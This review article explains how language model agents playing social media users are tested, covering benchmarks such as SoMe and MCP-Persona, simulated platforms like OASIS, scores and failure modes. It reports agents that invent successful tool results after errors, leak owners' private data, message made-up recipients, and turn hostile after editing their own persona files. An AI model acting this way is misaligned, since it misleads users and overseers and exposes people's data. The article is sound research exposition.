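# Evaluating language model agents that act autonomously as simulated social media users

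## What does it mean to test a model as a social media user?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to other text. As a chatbot, it produces an answer and then does nothing until the user types again. A language model agent is the same kind of program run in a loop. Software shows the model its situation, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and shows the model the result so that it can choose again. If the situation is a social media account, the model can do what any user can, such as search, like, reply, follow and post. The model usually also receives a persona, a written description of the person it should act as, including age, views, interests and past posts.

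People test these agents for different reasons, and an agent can do well by one group's standards and badly by another's. Product developers want to know whether an agent can manage an account or make sense of thousands of posts. Social scientists would like stand-ins for human users, to study a rumour or try a new moderation rule without experimenting on real people. Safety researchers want to know whether a model could run deceptive accounts by itself, and whether it would if asked.

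### Origins

The idea began as a design aid. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to fill mock Reddit communities with invented members. A designer entered the community's purpose, its rules and about ten sample personas. The system expanded these into 1,000 personas, including trolls, and wrote posts and replies for them. To test it, the researchers regenerated 50 real communities that had opened after GPT-3's release and showed participants one real and one generated conversation from each. Participants mistook the generated conversation for the real one in 41% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model only wrote the members' conversations; the members did not act over time. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 agents in a small game town. Each agent started from a one-paragraph description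 and had a written memory of its experiences, a routine for drawing broader conclusions from that memory, and a daily plan. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the agents spread invitations, and several turned up together at the right time.

Researchers soon applied the same components to social media. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Boundary and Persona Dynamic Shape A Better Social Media Agent*, built agents that could browse, like, reblog, comment, post and follow in a test environment based on Mastodon, an open-source network similar to Twitter. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports up to one million agents and 21 kinds of action on imitations of X and Reddit, while a 2023 simulator it lists had 1,000 agents and four kinds of action on an imitation of X. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)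 describes a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. In OASIS, many agents are inactive at any given moment, and some actions don't require a call to a language model.

### A worked example

The following example is invented and comes from no published test. The persona is a 38-year-old hospital nurse who cycles to work, follows local cycling policy and writes short, dry posts. The description also contains her ward, her street and her shift times. The feed, meaning the ordered list of posts that the platform shows to her account, has 40 posts in it: football, a lost cat, a road closure, and several about a new cycle lane. The task is to find a disputed claim about the lane, check it, reply in character, follow one relevant account and reveal no private data. A run might go like this:

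1. The agent reads the feed. Post 17 claims that the new lane has doubled ambulance response times, and eleven replies argue about it.
2. The agent searches for posts that mention ambulances and the lane. The software returns six, one of them from the ambulance service, with a link to its monthly figures.
3. The agent opens the link. The average response time was 8.1 minutes in the month before the lane opened and 8.2 minutes in the month after.
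4. The agent replies to post 17 in two sentences, with both figures and the link.
5. The agent looks up an account that posts the council's transport papers, and follows it.
6. The agent writes a closing message to report that it has finished, and the loop ends.

Each search, reply or follow in this list is a tool call, a structured request that the model writes and other software carries out. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, requires every tool to have a unique name and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The model sends a tool's name and some inputs, and gets back either a result or an error message that it can use to correct the inputs and try again. The tools differ from test to test. *SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) supplies eight, including SearchUser and RetrieveKnowledge. A tester may fill the feed with the same 40 saved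 posts every time, or may run an imitation platform where other accounts can answer the nurse.

A run is one whole attempt, from the first prompt to the closing message. Its trajectory is the complete record of the posts the agent saw, the reasoning it wrote, and every tool call and result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In the cycle-lane example, a tester would therefore look for a reply under post 17 rather than rely on the closing message. The tester would also repeat the run, because the same model with the same instructions can act differently each time.

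A test score reflects the combination of model, persona and surrounding software, and the persona can matter as much as the model. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents. When they changed only the persona file, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words, for a character told to speak rarely, to 261 words, for one designed to explain things. When they changed only the model, the average ranged from about 92 to 216 words. The comparison is rough because each version was a single agent, and an agent told to be brief would be expected to write short posts. Still, rewriting the persona may change the result more than swapping the model.

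### What "without oversight" means

In tests of this kind, "without oversight" means only that no human approves individual actions. Nobody read the nurse's reply before it appeared, for example. The tester still wrote the persona, chose the tools and set the task, and can read the trajectory afterwards. Many everyday products include an approval step that these tests leave out. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask the user to confirm operations.

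There is a lot of room between approving everything and approving nothing. Engineers have graded automation at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, with which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history of such scales. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role, and on the nurse's account they might look like this:

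- **Operator:** the user runs the account and occasionally asks the agent for a draft.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent split the work, so that one checks the ambulance figures while the other writes.
- **Consultant:** the agent does the work but asks the user about tone and priorities.
- **Approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential, such as posting in public.
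- **Observer:** the user can read a log and switch the agent off, and has no other control.

The same model can work at any of these levels, depending on how a developer sets up the software. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision and still affect very little. An account that can only like posts would be similar. Calling a social media agent autonomous is therefore not very informative without a list of its tools.

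Researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on a Reddit community where people invite arguments against their own views. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, the software selected posts, generated 16 candidate replies to each, had a language model rank them and posted the top-ranked one. But the summary calls the accounts "semi-automated" and reports that a researcher reviewed every comment. The team also told the community's moderators, who had not authorised the experiment, that it had "manually reviewed each comment posted" for harm, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Because of this human review, the experiment did not test how a model acts without oversight.

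On Moltbook, by contrast, a timer started each session and sent the agent a one-line instruction to check the platform and engage. Each agent went through roughly 400 sessions in the week, and no one approved individual posts. Wilson and colleagues still kept some control by barring every agent in advance from editing its own persona file, because other agents allowed to do so had drifted into hostile behaviour. Social Arena, the subject of The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other*, also runs its five models without human help, on live X accounts.

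An approval step can also be weaker than it looks, because people who approve a long series of actions may stop reading them. Someone who approves nothing may still be watching closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In a wider sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model made those classifications, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to social media. A programmer can usually undo an edit to a file, but people may read a public reply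 before it is deleted.

### Three things a test may ask

A tester may want to know whether the agent completes the task, whether it behaves as the described person would, or whether it could or would do harm, and each question needs different evidence.

Task completion is the easiest to check. An evaluator can see whether the reply is under the right post, compare its figures with the source, and search it for the ward's name.

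An agent's fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches that of the person or population it represents, and this is much harder to establish. The nurse in the example does not exist, so there is no record of what she would have written. A tester can judge whether the reply is plausible for such a person, which is roughly what the early studies did. A generated conversation is believable if participants cannot tell it from a real one, but that does not necessarily mean the community would have had that conversation, and *Social Simulacra* did not set out to predict one. To measure fidelity, a tester needs to compare the agent's behaviour with that of real people.

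High ability can make an agent less faithful to the user it simulates. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent should use only the knowledge its persona would have, so an agent playing a doctor should not give expert answers on law and physics. Real users also ignore most of what they see. OASIS includes "do nothing" among its 21 actions, and an agent faithfully simulating a tired nurse would probably choose it often.

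Harm depends partly on the setting. On an imitation platform, the nurse's reply deceives nobody because no human reads it. On a live network, it would deceive readers into believing that a nurse had written to them, even if every figure in it was correct.

Here are four more invented runs with the same persona and feed. In the last run, the tester has replaced the task with a harmful one.

| What the agent does | Completes the task? | Acts as the nurse would? | Does harm? |
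|---|---|---|---|
| Posts five correct paragraphs on traffic modelling and follows the council account | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Likes the post about the lost cat, skips the argument and stops | No | Quite possibly | No |
| Replies briefly and correctly, but names her ward and tonight's shift to sound convincing | No, because it reveals private data | In tone, yes | Yes |
| Receives orders to spread the false ambulance claim, and writes a dozen believable posts | Yes | In tone only | Yes, if real people read them |

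Testers use written criteria to decide which of these runs count as successes, and those criteria can be incomplete. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

In the fourth run, whether the model would spread the claim is also a separate question from how well it could. If it refuses, the tester learns that it would not do so when asked in those words, but learns almost nothing about how well it could have done it. If it agrees but produces a dozen clumsy posts that no one would believe, the tester learns that it would do harm but, at least in that run, could not do much.

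## Which tasks are set, and how well do models do them?

The errand in the cycle-lane example requires an agent to read a feed, check a claim, write in character and act on the platform. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, tend to test these abilities separately. In SoMe (Xue and colleagues, released December 2025, published at AAAI 2026), agents search a large collection of posts and answer questions about them. In *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), agents operate copies of a user's social media, messaging and email accounts. Neither benchmark gives the agent a character to play. Some newer ones do, but most of those have little to do with social media.

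### The eight tasks in SoMe

The SoMe database contains 9,164,284 posts, 6,591 user profiles and 25,686 reports that an agent can use to check claims. The posts come from 32 platforms, including X and the Chinese network Weibo, and most are in English or Chinese. Xue and colleagues bought some of the data from a commercial company, collected some from Weibo, and took the fact-checking material from two existing datasets. They converted pictures and videos into text, so the agents receive only text.

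The benchmark has 17,869 queries, divided unevenly among eight tasks:

| Task | Queries | What the agent has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time event detection | 568 | Which events in this place did people discuss during this hour? |
| Streaming event summarization | 154 | When and where did this event happen, and what happened? |
| Misinformation detection | 1,451 | How true is this post, on a six-step scale from "pants-fire" to "true"? |
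| User behaviour prediction | 3,000 | Will this user like (or repost, or comment on) this post? |
| User emotion analysis | 2,696 | Which of six emotions will this user feel about this post? |
| User comment simulation | 4,000 | Did this user write this comment? |
| Media content recommendation | 4,000 | Is this user interested in this post? |
| Social media question answering | 2,000 | A factual question about a topic or a user |

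Event detection, event summarization, misinformation detection and question answering are analysis tasks, similar to the agent looking up the ambulance figures in the cycle-lane example. In the other four tasks, the agent reads a particular user's profile and past posts and predicts something about that user, but doesn't take on their identity.

Some of the task names are misleading. In user comment simulation, the agent gets a post, a comment and a user, and judges whether that user wrote the comment. In an example from the marking instructions, the comment is about a birthday and a prize draw. The agent finds that the user mostly posts about the singer Jackson Yee and writes short greetings, and it concludes that the comment is probably someone else's. The task tests whether the agent can recognise an author. The agent never writes a comment, so it could do well without being able to write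 a convincing one.

The agents have eight tools. SearchPost finds posts by place and time, SearchTopic by topic, and SearchUser by author. RetrievePost finds the posts in a saved folder that best match a query, and RetrieveKnowledge does the same with the reports. DataFolder shows a folder's contents, PostClustering groups similar posts, and PostSummarization summarizes each group. All eight follow the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to software, so Xue and colleagues could give the same tools to models from different companies.

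None of these tools lets an agent like, follow, reply or post. An agent's calls may create a folder of search results, but they change nothing that another user could see. SoMe therefore doesn't test acting on a platform, but it still tests agents, because the model has to find the relevant posts itself, usually over several steps.

### One query from start to finish

One of the event-detection queries asks for events in Beijing that people discussed between 7 and 8 in the morning on 6 May 2025. A successful run would go roughly like this:

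1. The agent calls SearchPost with the place and the two times. The software finds 297 posts, saves them in a folder named after the place and times, and returns the folder's name.
2. Because 297 posts are a lot to read, the agent passes the folder's name to PostClustering, which sorts the posts into groups with similar meanings.
3. The agent calls PostSummarization. This tool sends each group back to the model under test, which writes a summary of it.
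4. The agent reads the summaries through DataFolder. It discards any that mention Beijing without describing something that happened there, and writes a list of events.

In the run that Xue and colleagues print, the model Kimi K2 failed at the second step. It miscopied the start time in the folder's name as 07:05 instead of 07:00. No folder had that name, so the software returned an error.

If a run reaches an answer, a model judge compares it with a reference answer that human annotators have checked against the posts. The judge gives 0 to 5 points each for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and the benchmark scales the average to 100, so marks of 3, 2 and 4 give a score of 60. The judge is Qwen3-32B, which is also one of the models being tested. For answers chosen from a fixed list, as in comment simulation, a model only extracts the choice from the agent's text, and the software checks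 it against the correct label.

### Scores on SoMe

Xue and colleagues tested 13 models released between mid-2024 and mid-2025, all now at least a generation old. The table gives the scores of five of the strongest, and its last column gives the lowest score among all 13. I calculated the "simple guess" column myself from the make-up of each task.

| Task | Simple guess | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Lowest of 13 |
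|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event detection | – | 47.6 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 44.3 | 3.4 |
| Event summarization | – | 36.2 | 44.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 20.8 |
| Misinformation detection | 17 | 50.2 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 26.5 |
| Behaviour prediction | 50 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 34.2 |
| Emotion analysis | 30 | 31.5 | 41.9 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 33.5 | 21.2 |
| Comment simulation | 50 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 58.3 | 54.9 | 55.0 | 31.1 |
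| Content recommendation | 50 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| Question answering | – | 64.2 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 31.1 |
| Average | – | 49.9 | 54.3 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 31.7 |

The average scores overstate how well the models predicted users. In behaviour prediction, comment simulation and content recommendation, half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so random guessing would score about 50. The best score on comment simulation, Kimi K2's 58.3, is only about eight points higher. Emotion analysis has six possible answers, but always answering "positive" would be right 30% of the time, and GPT-4o scored 31.5. GPT-4o had also produced the first version of the correct labels by reading users' actual comments, so it was evidently much better at identifying an emotion in a comment than at predicting one from a user's history.

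Some of the differences between tasks probably come from how Xue and colleagues chose the wrong answers. For behaviour prediction, they paired, for example, each post a user had liked with a random post the user had not liked. An agent can often tell these apart by topic, since a fan of a singer is more likely to have liked the post about the singer. For comment simulation, the wrong answer was another person's comment on the same post, so topic helps much less and the agent has to rely on the user's style and habits.

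Misinformation detection gives credit only for the exact label. If the correct label is "true", an agent gets no credit for answering either "mostly-true" or "pants-fire". DeepSeek-V3's score of 51 therefore doesn't show how often it mistook falsehood for truth.

Low scores have different causes in strong and weak models. Xue and colleagues recorded a completion rate, the share of queries on which an agent finished the task, whether or not its answer was right. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, completed only 30% of the event-detection queries. Qwen3-32B completed every emotion query but got two-thirds of them wrong. Training a model to reason did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same small base as Qwen3-8B, scored lower than Qwen3-8B on all eight tasks. It completed 70% of queries on average, compared with 97% for Qwen3-8B.

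Xue and colleagues don't report how well people do on the same queries. A person given a stranger's old posts might also struggle to recognise that stranger's comments, so a score in the fifties could reflect a weak model, an unpredictable user or both.

### Acting in copied accounts

A test in which agents actually send messages and edit calendars is harder to build. Tools for Instagram or Slack usually work only for someone who has logged in, a real account contains private data, and its contents change from day to day. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by copying the tools' behaviour into software that needs no login. They did so in four stages:

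1. They set up the real tools with test accounts. Human annotators wrote valid calls, and the researchers recorded the responses.
2. A language model altered those calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, using the wrong type of data, or combining inputs that contradict each other. The researchers ran these too and recorded the error messages.
3. From the recorded calls and responses, a language model wrote a Python program to imitate each tool.
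4. The researchers filled the imitation accounts with data, arranged as a tree. A user has chats, for instance, and each chat has messages. Some of the content came from real public posts with the users' names masked, and the researchers replaced sensitive details such as phone numbers with fakes.

Each program can be written as a function *f*(*C*, *x*) = (*C*′, *y*), where *C* is the stored state of the accounts, *x* is the agent's call, *C*′ is the state after the call and *y* is the response the agent sees. Searching for a message leaves the state unchanged, while creating a calendar event adds the event to *C*′, so a later search will find it.

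To check the copies, Wang and colleagues replayed 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace application with chats and calendars. Half had succeeded on the real service and half had failed. The copies agreed with the real tools on success or failure in 47 cases. Programs written from the tools' documentation alone, without recorded calls, agreed in only 29. The check covered only Lark, so the copies of Instagram and Reddit may be more or less accurate.

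The benchmark has 173 tasks. Wang and colleagues generated drafts from sequences of tool calls, removed details that a person would normally leave out, and had human annotators revise the results. In one task, a user wants to hold a project meeting before a conference deadline. The agent has to tell the project group, check whether everyone has confirmed over the past three days, update the meeting's description and create a follow-up meeting immediately afterwards. The reference solution uses seven tools:

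- one sends the announcement to the group;
- two list the group's members and its recent messages;
- two find the user's calendar and the existing meeting;
- one edits that meeting, and one creates the follow-up.

The user supplies the identifier of the group chat, but the agent has to discover the members, the calendar and the meeting by itself.

In the benchmark's name, "persona" refers to the user's accounts and the personal data in them. The agent works as that user's assistant and does not play a persona. It may write to a supervisor on the user's behalf, but the benchmark does not score whether the message sounds like the user.

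### Scores on MCP-Persona

Wang and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints, such as finding the right calendar, and a model judge gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The main score is the average over a task's checkpoints. They also reported how many tasks reached an average above 0.8, which is a better guide to whether an agent finished the job. These are the results for seven of the 13 models in the main table, published in June 2026:

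| Model | Overall score (%) | Score on social media tasks (%) | Tasks above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.5 | 48.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 37.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.3 | 38.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.9 | 23.4 | 1.8 |

The strongest agent nearly finished about one task in ten. Most of its score was partial credit for tasks that a user would have had to complete or correct. Surprisingly, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 20.7. This might be because the newer model worked poorly with the test's software.

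In Wang and colleagues' table, nine of the 13 models scored higher on social media than on email, workplace platforms or content management, although they describe email as the easiest category for most models. The social media results rest on little evidence. In the benchmark's single-application tasks, RedNote (the Chinese network Xiaohongshu), Instagram and Reddit together account for 119 of the 970 checkpoints, and Reddit alone for 14. RedNote also appears in tasks that combine several applications.

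All the models in the main table date from 2025 or earlier, but additional experiments included three from early 2026. When Wang and colleagues added irrelevant paragraphs to each task's background information, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus each scored 38.7, GPT-5 scored 37.0, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 33.0. Neither SoMe nor MCP-Persona has published scores for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so their results describe earlier agents and may badly understate how well current ones perform.

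### Where runs go wrong

The two benchmarks differ in ways that affect which mistakes an agent can make:

| | SoMe | MCP-Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 17,869 queries | 173 tasks |
| Typical work | Search, read and answer | Find information, then send, create or edit something |
| Length | Four kinds of call in the Beijing example | Seven calls in the meeting example, with a limit of 20 rounds |
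| Tools available | 8 | Up to 140 |
| Do actions change anything? | No | Yes, in the copied accounts |
| Best average | 54.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The averages are not comparable, because the benchmarks award points for different things. The failures are easier to compare.

**Choosing a tool.** On 100 event-detection queries from SoMe, the larger models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2, nearly always planned the sequence of tool calls correctly on the first attempt. Smaller models made many more mistakes. The choice is harder in MCP-Persona, where several applications can do similar things. In one task, the agent has to message the user's supervisor, Song Ke, to request leave. The accompanying data includes Song Ke's Lark identifier, but the agent sent the message through WeCom, a different workplace application, to a recipient it had made up. Some models did better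 when Wang and colleagues offered only the tools from the relevant applications. Scores rose from 40.5 to 42.2 for Qwen3.5-Plus and from 32.4 to 36.4 for MiniMax M2.5, but fell from 41.0 to 40.5 for GPT-5.

**Filling in the inputs.** An agent may choose the right tool and still give it the wrong information, as Kimi K2 did with the Beijing folder. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes wrapped its calls in a Python print command, which the SoMe software could not interpret. In MCP-Persona, a user asks for a colleague named Zhao to host a meeting and gives her phone number. The calendar tool needs her internal user ID, which another tool can look up from the number. Weaker models often skipped the lookup and entered the phone number or an invented ID.

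**Inventing results.** Xue and colleagues replaced tool responses with errors in 100 queries to see whether agents would respond as if they had succeeded. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 13% of cases, Qwen3-32B in 8% and Kimi K2 in 7%. An agent that cannot open the ambulance service's figures, for example, might make some up, and this is easy to miss because the answer may look normal.

**Sorting relevant from irrelevant material.** A search for posts about Beijing also finds posts that mention the city in passing, and a search for an event returns a lot of unrelated material. This noise may be one reason the best event-summarization score was only 44.9, but Xue and colleagues did not measure its effect separately. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by adding five irrelevant paragraphs to the background information without changing the instructions. GPT-5's score fell from 41.0 to 37.0, but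 Kimi K2.5's rose from 37.0 to 38.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to distracting information, but these results are too mixed to show a general weakness.

**Stopping early or losing the goal.** In MCP-Persona, some agents took a plausible action and stopped without looking for information the user had left out. Others lost track of their original instructions as long documents and earlier responses accumulated. Wang and colleagues found these patterns by reading a sample of failed runs and give no counts, so it is unclear how common each is.

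Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make any of these mistakes. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 201 smartphone tasks that took an average of 27.8 steps, most of them across more than one application. The paper's best agent system completed 51.7%. The best systems already exceeded 90% on AndroidWorld, an older test whose tasks averaged 14.3 steps and seldom involved several applications. The tests differ in more than length, since some *MobileWorld* tasks leave out essential information, such as an email address, which the agent has to request from a simulated user.

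The same mistake can also matter more when an agent's actions have lasting effects. In SoMe, a wrong folder name produces an error message and perhaps a lower score, whereas a leave request sent to the wrong person on a real account would be much harder to undo.

Written instructions for an application prevent some of these errors, but not consistently. On the RedNote tasks, a guide that Wang and colleagues refined by hand raised the score of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, from 25.0 to 35.9, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 31.3 to 28.1.

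### Newer tests with personas

Later work has tested whether a persona affects what an agent does as well as how it writes. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents long invented profiles and everyday errands that never mentioned the trait being tested. For example, an agent whose profile says the person is vegan might have to order dinner, and the test checks whether every item in the final order is free of animal products. The errands came in four forms: a questionnaire, a conversation, a website and a desktop application. Across 2,460 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%.

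Those results date from October 2026 and come from recent models, so they are a better guide to current ability than the SoMe scores. However, the models were less consistent, passing all four versions of the same errand only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time. The test also suits traits with clear consequences, such as a vegan who shouldn't order beef. A nurse who cycles to work could reasonably reply to, like or ignore a post about a cycle lane.

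In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the persona belongs to the person making the request. A language model plays that person and rewords each task as, say, a domain expert or a retired person would, and the agent under test has to work out what is wanted. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on the user's request but got a requirement wrong. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop, and the original marking scheme counted stopping as a failure. For example, one retired user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped as requested and the user gave it the highest rating, but the original scheme marked the task as failed.

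Two other projects are closer to everyday social media use. Tasks in *SentinelBench* (2026) require an agent to keep watching a feed and wait for the right moment to act, for instance to follow the next four artists who appear. *PsyMemBehav* (2026) is a framework for training models to simulate social media users. In its test task, a model receives a user's profile and memories along with a conversation thread, chooses what to respond to, and predicts whether the user would comment, like or repost. If it predicts a comment, it also writes the comment, which SoMe never requires.

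*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) is the nearest match to the errand in the cycle-lane example. It tested agents with personas on an imitation of Moltbook, the network for AI agents. The personas came from introductions that agents had posted on the real Moltbook. Each agent also had private information about an invented human owner, and 12 tools for browsing, voting, posting, replying and keeping notes. The researchers measured how often agents revealed the private information, but not whether they accomplished anything else.

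In one experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed single agents running on seven models in a saved copy of the network and let each agent make up to 50 tool calls. Most models leaked more private information as runs grew longer. Explicitly telling agents to keep the owner's information private reduced leaking posts and replies from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. The model judge that identified the leaks may have flagged harmless remarks, so the researchers treat these counts as upper bounds. In a separate simulation with 2,533 agents, 12.8% of replies revealed private information when the previous reply had done so, compared with 1.6% when it had not. An agent that passes a short privacy test alone may therefore behave differently in a long thread where other accounts are sharing personal details.

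## How are the feed and the platform built?

Test environments for social media agents differ mainly in how much they react to what the agent does. The simplest is a stored feed, a set of posts that the tester saves and shows unchanged in every run. The tester can add write actions, so that the software records the agent's likes and replies, but nobody responds to them. The most reactive kind is a simulated platform, where a ranking algorithm chooses what each account sees and other agents read, vote and answer. A more reactive environment lets the tester measure more, but it costs more and makes runs harder to compare.

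### Stored feeds

In a stored feed, every model has access to the same posts with the same like counts, so if one model finds the disputed ambulance claim and another misses it, the posts can't explain the difference. Xue and colleagues built SoMe this way. Most of the expense comes from obtaining the posts and paying people to check the correct answers before testing starts. Each run then costs little more than the calls to the model under test.

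Nobody in a stored feed can answer the agent, and this is the method's main limit. Suppose the nurse replies to post 17 with the two response times. On a real network, the post's author might delete the claim, ask for figures from a longer period, or accuse her of working for the council. With a stored feed, an evaluator can mark the reply for accuracy, tone and relevance, but can't find out whether it would have persuaded anyone, started a quarrel or gone unread. Showing the agent the replies that real users wrote next wouldn't help, because those users were answering someone else.

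For the same reason, a stored feed can't test whether the nurse stays polite after an insult or corrects an error when someone points it out.

### Stored feeds with write actions

In this design, as with the copied accounts in MCP-Persona, the software adds the agent's replies and follows to a copy of the saved data, where an evaluator can check them. The agent can also find its own earlier replies, so the evaluator can see whether it repeats or contradicts itself. The saved copy of Moltbook in *Got a Secret?* worked this way.

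Every run starts from the same copy, and other people's posts stay fixed throughout. The extra work is mostly programming the imitation tools and checking them against the real ones. Other users still don't respond to the agent's replies, so a tester can count how many false posts an agent tried to share but can't measure how far they would have spread.

### Simulated platforms

OASIS, a simulator by Yang and colleagues, stores its simulated X or Reddit in a database with tables for users, posts, comments, likes and follows. Another table records every action and its time. At each step, the software activates some of the agents and sends them a selection of posts. Each active agent writes a short reason and chooses one or more actions, and the software updates the database. Other agents may then see the result and react to it.

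The ranking algorithm decides what they see. For Reddit, OASIS uses a formula that Reddit once disclosed:

*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000

Here *u* and *d* are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds, and *t*₀ is a fixed moment in December 2005. The sign is 1 if upvotes lead, −1 if downvotes lead and 0 if they are equal. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with ten net upvotes ties with a post with one net upvote that appeared 12.5 hours later.

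The formula also gives the first vote a large effect on a post's score. For a post from August 2024, one net upvote gives a score of about 13,000, equal votes give 0, and one net downvote gives about −13,000. Yang and colleagues gave some false posts a single like or dislike at the start to see whether later agents would follow it. Unless the feed was long enough to show every post, that vote would also have changed how many agents saw the post, making imitation hard to separate from exposure.

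On the imitation of X, agents see popular posts from accounts they follow, plus posts from strangers. The score of a stranger's post is the product of three numbers:

- **Recency** starts at 1 for a new post and falls as the post ages.
- **Followers** counts as 1 for any author with fewer than 1,000 followers, and rises to 2 for an author with about a million.
- **Similarity** measures how closely the post matches the reader's profile and recent posts.

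When Yang and colleagues removed the recommendations, most posts stopped spreading early, usually after one popular account had broadcast them. Posts kept spreading only in some entertainment topics, where fans already followed each other closely.

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social media platform so that its operator can test policies before applying them to real users. Agents on imitations of X and Weibo see posts from accounts they follow, posts that suit their interests, and headlines that go to everyone. The operator can also set the probability that each account's posts get through the platform's filter. Agents can follow and unfollow each other, so the network changes as the simulation runs.

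In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, 20% of the accounts began by posting a false claim about a gun register. The final misinformation ratio was 40% with no intervention, and 24% when an algorithm used the agents' reactions to learn whose posts to hold back. A stored feed couldn't have produced this comparison. However, the researchers tested the algorithm on the same simulated users it had learned from, so it may have learned quirks of the simulator that real users don't share. The network was also sparse, with only 302 follow links among the 924 users sampled from X, so most posts must have reached agents through recommendations or headlines at first.

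Simulated platforms are expensive because every active agent needs a call to a language model. Yang and colleagues reported these running times for OASIS:

| Agents | Graphics processors (Nvidia A100) | Time per simulated step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4 | 50 seconds |
| 10,000 | 4 | 15 minutes |
| 1 million | 24 | Up to 2.8 hours |

The last figure assumes that the 60-step simulation took a full week, the maximum Yang and colleagues give. Ordinary agents had only a 1% chance of acting at each step, so about 10,000 were active at a time.

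A tester can hold the starting population and the platform's rules constant, but not the posts, because the agents write new ones. A simulated platform also can't measure what real people would do. The closest substitute is to replay a real event and compare the simulation with what happened. Yang and colleagues did this with 198 posts from collections of Twitter rumours, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated spread differed from the real spread by about 30% on average, and the simulated chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. The agents could only like, repost, follow or do nothing, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would have answered the nurse.

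### Dates and training data

A tester who saves a feed has to decide which posts to save and when. If the tester saves them a week after the events, the like counts may show which claims became popular. Posts that authors or moderators have since deleted will be missing, and these may include the false claims the tester most wants.

Each run therefore needs a simulated date, and the software should hide everything later than that date, including posts, replies, like counts, profile changes and linked pages. If the ambulance service corrects its figures on Tuesday, an agent acting on Monday shouldn't be able to find the correction. Researchers call it time leakage when an agent can see later information.

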